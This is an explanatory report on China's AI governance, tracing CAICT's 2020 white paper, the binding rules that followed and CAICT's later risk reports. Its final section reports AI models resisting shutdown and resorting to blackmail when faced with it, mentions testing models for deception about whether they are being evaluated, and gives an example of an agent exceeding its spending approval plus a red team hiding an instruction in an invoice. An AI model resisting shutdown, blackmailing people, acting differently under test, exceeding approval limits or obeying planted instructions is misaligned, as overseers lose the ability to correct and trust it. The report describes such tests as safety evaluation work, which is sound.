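# CAICT's 2020 AI Governance White Paper and China's path to governing AI

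## Who published the white paper, when, and with what authority

The *AI Governance White Paper* (人工智能治理白皮书) is a Chinese research report published in September 2020 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). It covers AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, ethical norms, company practices and technical measures by which a society steers artificial intelligence and limits its harms. CAICT is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes and oversees China's technology industry. AIIA is a CAICT-led group of companies and research institutions.

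In 2020 China had many statements of principle about AI but few enforceable rules, so the white paper's authority affects how it should be read. Because CAICT is a think tank and not a ministry, a white paper assigning companies a leading role in governing AI would be advice rather than policy, though the advice would come from people who work close to both the regulators and the companies.

### Date and authorship

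Arcesati's (2021) study for the German research institute MERICS, *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests*, includes a timeline of Chinese work on AI ethics from July 2017 to September 2020. The timeline lists the white paper and credits it to CAICT and AIIA. An endnote in the web edition, titled *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, cites the white paper under CAICT's name alone. It gives the file's address on CAICT's website and an access date of 20 October 2020, so the file was online by then.

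The address narrows the date further. The file is in a folder for September 2020, and its name contains the digits 20200928. CAICT seems to build such names from the date. CSET's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published by a research centre at Georgetown University, is an English translation of a paper that CAICT co-wrote the following year. The Chinese original has 20210709 in its file name, and a policy database entry, Digital Policy Alert's *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gives its publication date as 9 July 2021. One match is weak evidence, and a file name shows at most when somebody uploaded a file. September 2020 is secure, and 28 September is a likely guess at the day.

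### A ministry's think tank

Arcesati describes CAICT as "the top government-affiliated think tank for tech policy issues", and CSET's translators call it a state think tank. It had written about AI for some years before 2020, sometimes with companies. In 2017 it produced a book with three units of the internet company Tencent. According to MERICS, the book contains one of China's earliest in-depth discussions of AI safety. CAICT also published an *AI Security White Paper*, parts of which are available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*. The paper divides AI security into the security risks AI creates, the uses of AI for security, and the management system that should control the risks while promoting the uses.

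CAICT's papers often end in recommendations, which show roughly where its authority stops. MERICS notes that in a 2018 white paper, CAICT recommended more vigorous use of AI in public-security work, including automated censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. In the 2021 paper on trustworthy AI, CAICT and its co-authors called for more legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). CAICT depends on others, such as lawmakers, insurers and police forces, to act on these proposals. It has better access to them than most institutes do, but they are free to ignore its advice.

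### The industry alliance

AIIA was founded in October 2017. Accounts differ on who led its founding. The introduction to New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of one of the alliance's documents, follows AIIA's own website in saying that a group of institutions led by CAICT launched the alliance. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) says the group was led by four state bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, which does the state's economic planning; the Ministry of Science and Technology; MIIT; and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It also lists CAICT among the founding institutions, so the two accounts are compatible. Probably the state bodies gave the direction and institutes such as CAICT did the organising.

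The alliance grew quickly. New America counted a little over 400 members in June 2019, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, the security company 360, Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Luong and Arnold used a March 2020 membership list with 567 names, although the alliance itself reported 630 members. They checked each member's website, press coverage and commercial database entries, and found 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities. Only 158 of the companies sold nothing but AI.

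AIIA is formally an industry body, and a Chinese news report at its founding described it as "driven by the market and dominated by companies". Luong and Arnold doubt that description because state-owned enterprises and government members make up nearly half of the vice-chairs, the highest of the alliance's three membership tiers, compared with 19 percent of board members and 9 percent of ordinary members. They infer that AIIA's activities reflect the central government's priorities, possibly more than the industry's where the two differ.

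The inference is reasonable, but seat counts cannot show who drafts a given document, and Luong and Arnold acknowledge that state-owned enterprises do not follow every order from above. Their evidence about money is more direct. AIIA runs national competitions through which the state supports companies it favours. In 2018 iDeepWise, which specialises in brain-inspired AI, won the alliance's medical AI contest. It received 500,000 yuan in cash (about $75,000), 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years, and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. A small company that could win similar support has little reason to quarrel with the alliance in public.

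CAICT helped found AIIA and leads it, so the two names on the white paper are less independent of each other than they look. AIIA's name doesn't prove that several hundred companies agreed with the text, or even read it. But the alliance does give CAICT an ongoing way to talk to industry. Its ten working groups, including one on policy and regulation, collect views from public and private partners and publish papers on their subjects. Through them, officials can learn what companies would accept and companies can learn what officials are considering, before a ministry has drafted anything and without either side committing to a rule.

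### What "white paper" means here

In Britain a white paper is a government document that sets out plans for legislation, and China's State Council, the country's cabinet, also publishes white papers that state official positions. CAICT and AIIA use the term for something more modest. AIIA (2022), a paper on intellectual property in the AI industry, reports that every year since 2018 an AIIA working group had assembled a research team from member organisations, lawyers, companies and patent specialists, and had published the team's findings as a white paper. Eleven organisations took part in 2018, 21 in 2019 and more than 50 in 2020. These white papers are collaborative studies, and their authority comes from the number and quality of their contributors.

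CAICT's copyright notices support the same conclusion. Its 2019 white paper on AI and data security, *人工智能数据安全白皮书*, requires anyone who reuses the text or its views to credit CAICT's security institute, not MIIT, as the source. In the preface to its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT describes its 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI as part of its accumulated research.

Some well-informed readers nonetheless give such papers more authority. In an interview with the German political foundation KAS, Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of China's AI policy, counted white papers on AI standards by CAICT and a similar institute among China's "top-level documents", alongside the State Council's plan for AI. Arcesati cites the 2020 white paper's view that companies are the main governing entities in the near term as a sign of what China's leadership thinks, but adds that regulators ultimately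 set the rules.

An institute under a ministry is unlikely to publish a view the ministry rejects, so a CAICT paper is decent evidence of what people around MIIT found acceptable in 2020. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which leads on many of the binding AI rules, is a separate body, and a paper from MIIT's institute does not commit it to anything.

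### What China already had in 2020

The plan to which Ding referred is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which the State Council issued in July 2017. It is best known for the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, argued that the plan mattered just as much for its intentions about governance. For these the State Council set three dates:

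- By 2020, China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations for AI in some areas.
- By 2025, it was to have an initial system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies, together with a framework for assessing security.
- By 2030, that system was to be comprehensive.

The State Council also asked for an ethical framework for human-machine collaboration and codes of conduct for developers and designers of AI products. CAICT and AIIA published their white paper in 2020, the year of the first deadline, when the legal system the State Council wanted by 2025 was still mostly unwritten.

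Much of what did exist dates from May and June 2019. In May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute supported by the science ministry and the city government, published the *Beijing AI Principles*, a set of 15 principles on the development, use and governance of AI. On 17 June 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, a national committee set up by the office in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan, published *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), known in English as the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI*. The committee gathered suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and asked for comments before it settled on eight principles. Under these principles, AI should live in harmony with people, treat them fairly, spread its benefits widely, respect privacy, and remain safe and under human control. Those who develop and use AI should share responsibility for it and cooperate openly,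 and its governance should be "agile", with oversight adjusted as the technology develops.

Arcesati considered the principles the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics as of 2021. Companies were involved here too, as the committee's seven members included executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. Arcesati also warns against assuming that the principles' terms mean what they would in Europe. "Societal security" implies stability and a collective wellbeing that the Communist Party defines, and it ranks individual freedoms second.

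The principles are short and general and carry no penalties, but some Chinese scholars have cited them. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a survey of Chinese academic writing, found 110 papers that referred to an ethical guideline. Of these, 21 cited the *Governance Principles*, more than cited any other Chinese government guideline. Forty cited the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, and 37 cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

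AIIA's own contribution was the *Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline*, which it released as a draft on 31 May 2019, with comments open until 30 June. Self-discipline (自律) here means self-regulation, through rules that companies set for themselves without legal penalties. The draft has 18 articles, and several are more concrete than anything in the eight principles. Signatories would ensure people can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of losing control. They would work towards algorithms whose logic and decisions people can explain, predict, trace and verify. They would also build ethical reviews into their AI work, and settle rights and obligations at each stage from research to operation, so that it is quickly clear who is responsible when harm occurs.

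The draft is vague about what happens to a company that signs and then does none of this. Signatories promise to obey existing law, and AIIA encourages them to "accept society's supervision". The draft includes no fines, inspections or expulsion procedure, only a commitment to build up industry supervision over time. New America's translators could not tell whether all of AIIA's members would sign a final version. They also called the alliance "pseudo-official", whereas *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* describes the pledge as a private-sector document with government endorsement. New America's description seems more accurate, given who holds AIIA's senior seats.

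Baidu, Tencent and Megvii had also each published their own ethical principles, with similar passages on safety, human oversight, privacy and accountability. Megvii went further than most and set up an ethics committee to oversee its principles, but one international expert listed as a member told the trade publication IPVM that they had never joined. Arcesati judges that few companies had turned their commitments into concrete procedures.

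Binding rules existed in some areas. Health regulators had issued criteria for assessing medical devices that use deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and national rules covered the testing of self-driving cars on public roads. Public anger could also lead to new rules quickly. In August 2019 an app called ZAO, which let users put their faces into video clips, caused an outcry over privacy and copyright, and regulators ordered its parent company to take corrective action. Soon afterwards the authorities required online services to review and label audio and video made with deep learning, and banned using the technique to create or spread fake news.

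## What the white paper says about risks, other countries and China's path

A search did not find the white paper's full text, so this section relies on two later works that each describe part of its argument. Both parts concern China's path, meaning who should govern AI and how. Neither work describes the white paper's list of risks or any comparison with other countries. CAICT's 2018 and 2022 reports show what the institute thought about those subjects before and after the white paper, but they are not evidence of what it wrote in 2020.

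### Risks, before and after 2020

In its 2018 *AI Security White Paper*, which New America translated in part, CAICT sorted the risks into six categories. Four concerned cyberspace:

- weaknesses in networks and in the software used to build AI
- biased, altered or leaked data
- faulty or opaque algorithms
- harmful content

CAICT expected these risks to spread as AI became part of the wider economy, so it also listed risks to society, such as unemployment, and risks to national security, including the political system. It blamed some of the danger on immature technology and some on malicious use.

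CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022), a survey of AI policy, technology and applications, instead divides the risks into three groups. The first comes from defects in the technology. The second is the strain on existing law, for example over who is responsible when a surgical robot or a driver-assistance system is involved in an accident. The third is damage to ethics and social order, as when the payments company Xsolla dismissed 147 employees it had classed as "unengaged" using an algorithm.

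Neither list has a separate category for losing control of advanced AI. In 2018 CAICT hoped that international research would help AI move from specialised towards general intelligence. In its 2021 paper on trustworthy AI, which CSET translated, it urged caution in such research. The 2020 white paper was published between these two statements, and these reports don't show which view it was closer to.

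### Other countries

In the 2022 paper, CAICT described the European Union as moving steadily from ethics to regulation, the United States as keeping oversight cautious to promote innovation, and China as advancing ethical norms and law together. CAICT could not have made much of that comparison when the white paper came out in September 2020. The EU's draft AI Act, its main evidence about Europe, dates from April 2021 (it became law in 2024). In 2020 the EU had ethics guidelines and a policy paper but no bill, so its formal policy was closer to China's than it looked to CAICT two years later. The American executive order that CAICT treated as setting the tone for US policy already existed, as did the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, all from 2019.

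### Who should govern, and how

CAICT's clearest account of the scheme is also in the 2022 paper, which cites the *AI Governance White Paper* by title. Under this scheme, government, industry bodies, companies and the public all take part in governing AI. They combine "soft law", such as ethical principles, with "hard law", meaning legislation and regulations. The aim is for technology to do good and benefit humanity, and for AI to develop in a healthy and orderly way. The passage includes a diagram of the governance mechanism, but CAICT says it compiled the diagram itself, so it may not come from the earlier document.

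Few people would object to a scheme this broad, but it leaves open who prevails when a company and a ministry disagree. MERICS reports a more specific claim, that companies are the main governing entities in the near term. The two accounts are compatible, since companies can be the main participants without being the only ones. MERICS doesn't give the white paper's reasons for the claim or say who was to take the lead later.

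In other reports, CAICT did give reasons for relying on companies. In 2018 it argued that large internet platforms held so much data that their conduct affected users' rights and the security of society. It wanted the platforms to discipline themselves, but also wanted closer supervision, a single law on personal information and clearer rules on liability. In 2022 it wrote that companies work on the front line of AI research and use, and so have to deal with public distrust directly. These passages can't establish why CAICT relied on companies in 2020, but they make it unlikely that it saw self-regulation as a lasting substitute for law.

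MERICS accepts part of the case for companies because they build and run the systems and want to avoid a backlash from regulators or the public. But safeguards take time and money, and the government is often a major customer, so a company that sells surveillance tools to the police has little reason to restrict their use.

### Facial recognition as an example

Facial recognition shows how the four participants can work on one problem, whether or not the white paper discusses it. Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, spoke about the technology at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2020, two months before the white paper came out. According to Xinmin Weekly (2020), he said that Megvii had brought facial recognition into finance five years earlier, when there were no industry standards or laws to follow, and had decided to govern the technology while developing it. Although Megvii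 was already governing itself, he now wanted the state to set national standards for pricing and exchanging data.

In 2019 a man sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over its facial-recognition entry system and won. In 2020 AIIA, an industry body, published its first assessments of the trustworthiness of commercial AI systems, covering 16 systems from 11 companies. Binding rules followed in 2021. A Supreme People's Court interpretation on facial recognition came into force in August, and the Personal Information Protection Law in November.

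These rules apply mainly to companies. Shortly before the law was final, MERICS judged that China's data rules left the government with almost unrestrained power to collect and use citizens' data for policing. The scheme includes the state as one of those governing AI, but hardly any rules limited the state's own use of facial recognition.

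## Companies or the state: who has governed AI in China since 2020

The Chinese state has moved faster to govern AI than CAICT's 2020 white paper suggested it would. The white paper predicted that companies would take the lead in the near term, which was plausible in 2020, when China had many AI principles and few AI laws. The state's first binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect 18 months after the white paper came out, and four more sets of rules followed by July 2026.

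### The argument over self-regulation

The main argument for self-regulation is that companies understand their own systems best. MERICS gives some evidence for this. Chinese technology companies were often studying how to protect privacy in machine learning and defend deep-learning systems against deliberately misleading inputs before the government paid much attention to either. In self-driving cars, a security laboratory at Baidu led work on China's first technical specification for the information security of connected vehicles. A ministry would probably have struggled to write the specification alone.

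Another worry is that early law may hinder a young industry, because rules are slow to change and compliance costs money. Chinese universities and legal institutes tried to address this in a model AI law they published in April 2024. According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), their draft would have required licences only for AI activities on a restricted list. Other activities would have needed only registration, so that compliance did not disrupt businesses' plans.

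The first of Arcesati's three objections to relying on companies was that their principles mostly lacked concrete measures for the problems they named, such as unfair algorithms. Under Tencent's principles, the most detailed at the time, AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, but these requirements are far too general to test a product against.

MERICS links Yitu, SenseTime, CloudWalk and even Megvii, which has an ethics committee, to the development of software for tracking ethnic minorities. It also reports that Alibaba developed facial recognition that could pick out Uighurs. Arcesati doubted that companies could push back much against the party-state even if they wanted to.

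The third was the state's own freedom to use citizens' data. The draft privacy law also applied to government bodies, but Arcesati expected it to do little to limit surveillance because those bodies could always invoke national security or the public interest.

According to MERICS, China's leadership sees no contradiction between promoting AI ethics and using AI for mass surveillance, a combination that looks hypocritical to many outsiders. The leadership puts collective stability ahead of individual rights, as its use of "societal security" in the 2019 principles implied. It sees stability as a condition and a result of economic growth, which AI is supposed to bring. The party claims to be the only legitimate representative of the collective, so it judges algorithms by their effect on the collective more than on the individual. By this reasoning, using AI against Uighurs, some of whom the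 leadership regards as a terrorist threat, is compatible with protecting the majority from harmful AI.

This is an outside reconstruction of the leadership's thinking, but later events can test it. It implies that the state will restrict companies most tightly where AI can influence public opinion, and will place few limits on itself.

### Five sets of binding rules

The change began in September 2021, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and eight other bodies published guidelines on governing algorithms that called for registration, inspections, risk monitoring and security assessments. The five main sets of binding rules on AI services followed, and all were in force in December 2026.

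| Subject | Issuing bodies | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | CAC, MIIT, the public security ministry and the market regulator | 1 March 2022 |
| Synthetic media | CAC, MIIT and the public security ministry | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI | CAC and six other bodies, including MIIT | 15 August 2023 |
| Content labelling | CAC, MIIT, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator | 1 September 2025 |
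| Human-like AI services | CAC, the state planning commission, MIIT, the public security ministry and the market regulator | 15 July 2026 |

The rules on recommendation algorithms cover news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shopping. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) set out the main duties in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview of China's AI rules. Providers must register any algorithm that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and must assess its security. They must let users turn off personalised recommendations and explain the basic logic behind them. They may not use customers' preferences or buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The Joint Pledge had only asked companies to work towards explainable algorithms.

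China's rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, apply to AI-generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people. Providers must label content that could mislead the public. China had already required labels on such audio and video in 2019, after the ZAO affair. A more significant change was that companies supplying the underlying technology must register, as well as those offering the service, according to Xie and colleagues.

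Providers of generative AI services to the public must use lawfully obtained training data and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". If a service can influence public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) notes that the authorities revised these rules considerably before they took effect. The April 2023 draft said that generated content should be true and accurate, which no provider of a language model could have guaranteed. The final version calls for effective measures to make output more accurate, and exempts companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. Worry about hindering a young industry evidently helped soften the rules, though it did not stop them.

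Shanghai announced 2 newly registered generative AI services on 15 July 2026, including Apple's, and 16 more on 27 July, according to headlines in the business outlet Yicai (2026). These registrations are evidence that companies comply before launch, but they provide little evidence of how closely officials watch a service afterwards.

Since September 2025, providers have had to add visible or audible labels to AI-generated content that might confuse the public, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden labels and warn users when material is, or appears to be, AI-generated. A mandatory national standard specifies how to apply the labels, so companies no longer choose their own methods.

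The rules on **human-like AI services** deal mainly with AI companions. CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*. The final version followed on 10 April. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists its main provisions as content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users. Services may not, for example, generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional responses, as Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports.

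Here too the scope changed between draft and final text. The draft, as published by the news site Huanqiu (2025), covered products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final text, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), covers only services that provide *continuing* emotional interaction, so a chatbot that offers a few kind words to an annoyed customer seems to fall outside it.

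Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, still find the definitions imprecise and the position of the regulated parties unclear. They want different duties for direct and indirect providers. They also object that the rules identify vulnerable users by a single criterion, and they want mental condition considered too.

### How the arguments held up

Events mostly support Arcesati's first objection. On prices, labels and users' choices, regulators replaced general promises with specific duties. But companies still had to govern themselves where the state had not yet written a rule. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that the earlier regulations, including those on generative AI, gave only limited guidance on ethics, autonomous agents and human-like services. For about three years after the generative AI rules took effect, providers largely decided for themselves what to do when a user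 became emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

Companies are still the "main governing entities" in the sense that they do most of the daily work, such as assessing their own systems, labeling content and watching for users in trouble. But from 2022 they lost the role of deciding the rules in one area after another. A regulator now decides what work they must do and can hold them liable for doing it badly.

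The objections about surveillance look as strong as they did in 2021. The five sets of rules cover online services and services to the public, so they don't directly address a company that sells an analysis system to the police. The registration requirements also fit the stability reasoning that MERICS describes, since they apply to services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. But that reasoning does not explain everything, because the bans on unfair pricing and the protections for minors serve individual users. Public anger over privacy had been pushing regulators to protect users since before 2020.

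Ethics, traditionally left to self-regulation, has also become more formal. In April 2026 ten government departments issued trial measures on reviewing the ethics of AI work. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) say in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the measures turn abstract principles into procedures that companies can carry out and others can check.

### A comprehensive law that keeps slipping

Government departments issued all five sets of rules, which rest on broader laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. China has been planning a general AI law since 2023, when the State Council said it would work towards a draft, according to DigiChina. Its 2024 plan was to submit the draft to the legislature that year, Akin Gump reports. No law followed, and the 2025 plan was only to "promote the legislative work for AI development".

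The State Council used firmer language in May 2026, saying it would "accelerate comprehensive legislation". Zhang, in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, calls this the first confirmation that a comprehensive law was coming, though earlier plans had already promised some kind of AI law. The legislature listed AI legislation for review for the third year running. On 3 November, a state planning commission official again promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the promise, noted that China still had no national law dedicated to AI.

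Three days later, the legislature's standing committee closed its session without passing an AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on subjects including corruption and Antarctica, and the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI law. The committee usually meets about every two months, so China almost certainly still had none in early December 2026.

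Lawmakers have made a smaller change by adding AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law. CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) describes the proposal, which the legislature adopted in October 2025. The amendment took effect in January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision, but adds few specific duties for companies. Provinces and cities have also been writing their own AI laws, which 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents as trial runs for national regulation.

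The government can regulate AI faster through departmental rules than through a general law. The rules on human-like AI took effect less than seven months after the public draft, while the general law has been in planning for more than three years. But the departmental rules are organised around particular products, so gaps remain until officials notice a problem and write another rule.

### What a count of policy texts shows

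Liu and Yang (2026), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, tried to measure the balance between binding and softer tools. They searched the websites of central party and government bodies for policy texts from January 2017 to April 2024, using keywords such as "data", "algorithm" and "ethics". After removing duplicates, they kept the 42 most relevant texts. They hand-coded each text in two rounds for the issues it addressed, the groups it governed and the type of tool it was.

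Of the 42 texts, 22 (52 percent) were laws and regulations, nine were plans, six were standards and five were statements of principle. Liu and Yang conclude that hard regulation dominates and soft constraints are too weak. They worry that compliance costs could crowd out innovation, and recommend combining regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) with industry self-regulation in fast-moving fields such as generative AI. They want stricter law for uses that affect basic rights, such as biometric identification and public surveillance.

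Only five of the texts date from 2017 to 2020, compared with ten from 2021, 13 from 2022 and 12 from 2023. The state therefore turned to rule-making almost immediately after the white paper.

The finding about soft tools is less secure. A search of official websites will miss most company codes and industry pledges, which are the main instruments of self-regulation, so the method favours state rules. The sample also includes general data laws that apply well beyond AI. Data protection accounts for 55 percent of the issues coded, and among the texts that address AI governance as a whole, Liu and Yang find that soft law leads. With so few texts, a single coding decision can also change the ranking. Liu and Yang classed the 2021 *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* as a standard, and classing it as a statement of principle would have reversed the order of the two smallest categories.

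Counting texts also cannot show what happens after publication. A law that inspectors apply every week and one that they ignore each add one to the total. Finding out whether hard regulation dominates would require figures on inspections, penalties, rejected registrations and withdrawn services. It would also help to know how often companies changed a product because of their own principles, though that is harder to find out.

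### Foresight and influence

The white paper anticipated part of this history. CAICT's later summary describes a mixture of ethical principles and enforceable law, and China ended up with both. The white paper also limited companies' leading role to the near term, which left room for the state to take over, though that happened sooner than "near term" might suggest.

None of this shows that the white paper caused the rules. The State Council had asked in 2017 for an initial system of AI laws by 2025, and the legislature had published a draft of the Data Security Law in July 2020, two months before the white paper. Regulators and CAICT were responding to the same instructions and scandals, so their ideas would probably have overlapped even if no regulator had read the paper.

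The white paper could plausibly have influenced the rules through MIIT, CAICT's parent ministry. MIIT helped issue all five sets, and its officials could easily have drawn on the institute's research. But CAC led the work. Liu and Yang, who trace Chinese AI governance through official principles, standards and regulations, do not mention the white paper. This omission is only weak evidence against its influence, because they were studying government documents and Chinese regulations rarely credit think tanks.

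Better evidence of the white paper's influence would be an account by someone who drafted the rules, or an unusual provision that appeared first in the white paper and then in a regulation. The two ideas that later works attribute to it are too general for that comparison. Many governments combine principles with law, and regulators soon moved away from the more distinctive idea, that companies should lead for a time.

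## Which risks count: from the white paper to CAICT's reports of 2026

A second dispute is about which dangers AI governance should address and how to measure them. One approach is to focus on faults that engineers can find in a product today, such as biased results or leaked data. A broader approach also includes harms that are much harder to test for, such as mass unemployment, help with making weapons, or the loss of human control over AI. In its 2021 paper on trustworthy AI, CAICT mostly took the narrower approach. By January 2026 it was also writing about AI models that resist being shut down.

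### Trustworthy AI in 2021 and 2022

CAICT wrote the 2021 paper with JD Explore Academy, which CSET describes as a think tank under the online retailer JD. The two institutes name stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns about AI in their preface. In *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), CAICT summed up the risks in the 2021 paper as unsafe algorithms, opacity, discrimination in data, unclear liability and leaks of private information.

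Most of these are faults in a product, and many of the proposed remedies are technical. One proposal is that companies make more use of federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their raw data, and of differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. CSET presents both as ways to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. They also protect personal data, but a bank can't use either to check whether its lending model is fair or to explain why the model refused a customer.

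The proposals for new laws and commercial insurance deal with failures of the techniques, since a law can settle who is liable and an insurer can pay the victim. The call for caution over artificial general intelligence fits less well with the rest, because nobody had built such systems in 2021 and so a company could not check its products for the danger.

CAICT gave safety a more prominent place in its 2022 *Artificial Intelligence White Paper*. It expected technological innovation, engineering, and "trustworthiness and safety" to guide the development of AI from then on. The main task for companies was to apply abstract principles throughout an AI system's life, from design to use. The risks were also broader than in 2021 and now included damage to social order.

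### The 2024 report and its four steps

In the December 2024 report, whose title means *AI Risk Governance Report*, CAICT sorted risks by where they arise. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, meaning its data, models, software and computing infrastructure. Derivative risks come from its use, and CAICT arranged them by who suffers:

- **people and organisations**, for example through leaked secrets or fraud, such as a deepfake scam in Hong Kong that cost HK$200 million
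- **the state and society**, through false information, political interference or lost jobs
- **humanity as a whole**, through energy use and carbon emissions, or the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Loss of control has only a small place in this scheme. CAICT reports that foreign governments and scientists worry about it. In its own list, however, CAICT groups it with wrong decisions as an operating fault and does not include it among the risks to humanity.

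The report is also CAICT's fullest defence of a leading role for companies. Although three sets of binding rules were in force by then, CAICT called companies the core entities in governing AI risk. It argued that legislation is too slow to keep up with the technology, that regulators cannot follow AI products across borders, and that so many firms contribute to one product that somebody has to coordinate them. These arguments support industry standards and testing tools, but they don't explain why a company would act on a risk that does it no harm.

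CAICT's method for companies has four steps: system governance, risk identification, risk assessment and risk response. For example, suppose a manufacturer orders parts using an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software. A manager must approve any order above 50,000 yuan, but the agent sometimes places one without approval.

**System governance** begins before anything goes wrong. The manufacturer sets up a risk team under a senior manager, with specialists in law and security, and decides who is responsible at each stage. It also trains its staff, writes an emergency plan and agrees with the agent's supplier on how to divide responsibility. These steps should establish who may raise the agent's spending limit and who can switch it off.

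**Risk identification** covers both the technology and its use. A "red team" plays the attacker and might hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice to see whether the agent obeys it. A "blue team" builds defences against the attacks that succeed. CAICT warns that testing will miss many attacks, so the manufacturer also has to monitor the agent in use for unusual orders.

**Risk assessment** estimates the potential loss from each risk, based on how likely it is and how much damage it would do. If the agent places six unapproved orders a year and each costs 200,000 yuan on average, the expected loss is 1.2 million yuan a year, before any legal costs or harm to the company's reputation. The manufacturer then compares the risk with the level it is willing to accept. CAICT gives high priority to a risk far above that level, medium to one about equal to it and low to one far below it, but does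 not say how to rank a risk only somewhat above it. If the manufacturer can accept a loss of 100,000 yuan a year, the risk from the agent is a high priority.

**Risk response** means choosing whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. If a high-priority risk has no quick remedy, the company should postpone or cancel the system. Here the manufacturer has a cheap remedy, which is to have the payment software reject any large order that lacks a manager's code. If that stops 95 percent of the unapproved orders, the expected loss falls to 60,000 yuan. The manufacturer can then deploy the agent, keep monitoring it and perhaps insure against the remaining loss. Insurance was a policy proposal in 2021 and had become an ordinary option by 2024.

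The arithmetic works here because orders have prices and the manufacturer bears the loss, but it works badly for the largest risks on CAICT's list. In 2026 CAICT acknowledged that companies can hardly calculate the probability that AI will replace jobs or help someone make a biological weapon. Each company also decides what risks it will accept, even when other people would suffer the harm. CAICT notes that law, industry standards and social ethics affect that decision. It asks the government for a common standard for grading risks but sets no limits of its own.

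### The 2026 report

CAICT released *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, its report on AI safety governance for 2025, in January 2026. In the preface, CAICT names four earlier reports as its basis: the 2021 paper on trustworthy AI, the *AI Safety Framework* of 2022, the *AI Governance Blue Book* of 2024 and the 2024 risk report. The 2020 white paper is not among them. CAICT had also presented its 2024 method as a continuation of the 2021 paper. The *Blue Book* may have replaced the white paper as CAICT's general work on governance. The omission doesn't mean that CAICT rejected the white paper, which it still cited in 2022.

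The 2026 report keeps the division between inherent and derivative risks but adds newer examples. It classes emotional dependence on chatbots as a derivative risk, and hallucination, when a model presents invented content as fact, as an inherent one. In CAICT's own tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10 percent of outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30 percent.

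The larger change is that CAICT now treats loss of control as a problem with evidence behind it. It cites an experiment by the research group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs when faced with being shut down. These tests show that such behaviour is possible, but the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use because researchers designed the situations to provoke bad behaviour. CAICT names only American models in this passage, so it gives no evidence of how often Chinese models do the same.

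CAICT also discusses future AI that surpasses human intelligence and may even be self-aware. It is very uncertain whether such a system would act in line with humanity's core interests, whereas in 2018 it was much more hopeful about general intelligence.

Its advice to companies has two strands, management and technology, which run through three stages:

- During **development**, companies should screen training data, teach models to refuse harmful requests and test them for deception. One method is to mislead a model about whether it is in training, under test or in real use, so that it cannot save its good behaviour for the test.
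- For **deployment**, they should check the code and the computing environment, and add guardrails that filter keywords, detect harmful intent and limit what agents may do.
- In **use**, they should control access, label AI content and watch for trouble, including signs that a user is becoming too attached to a chatbot.

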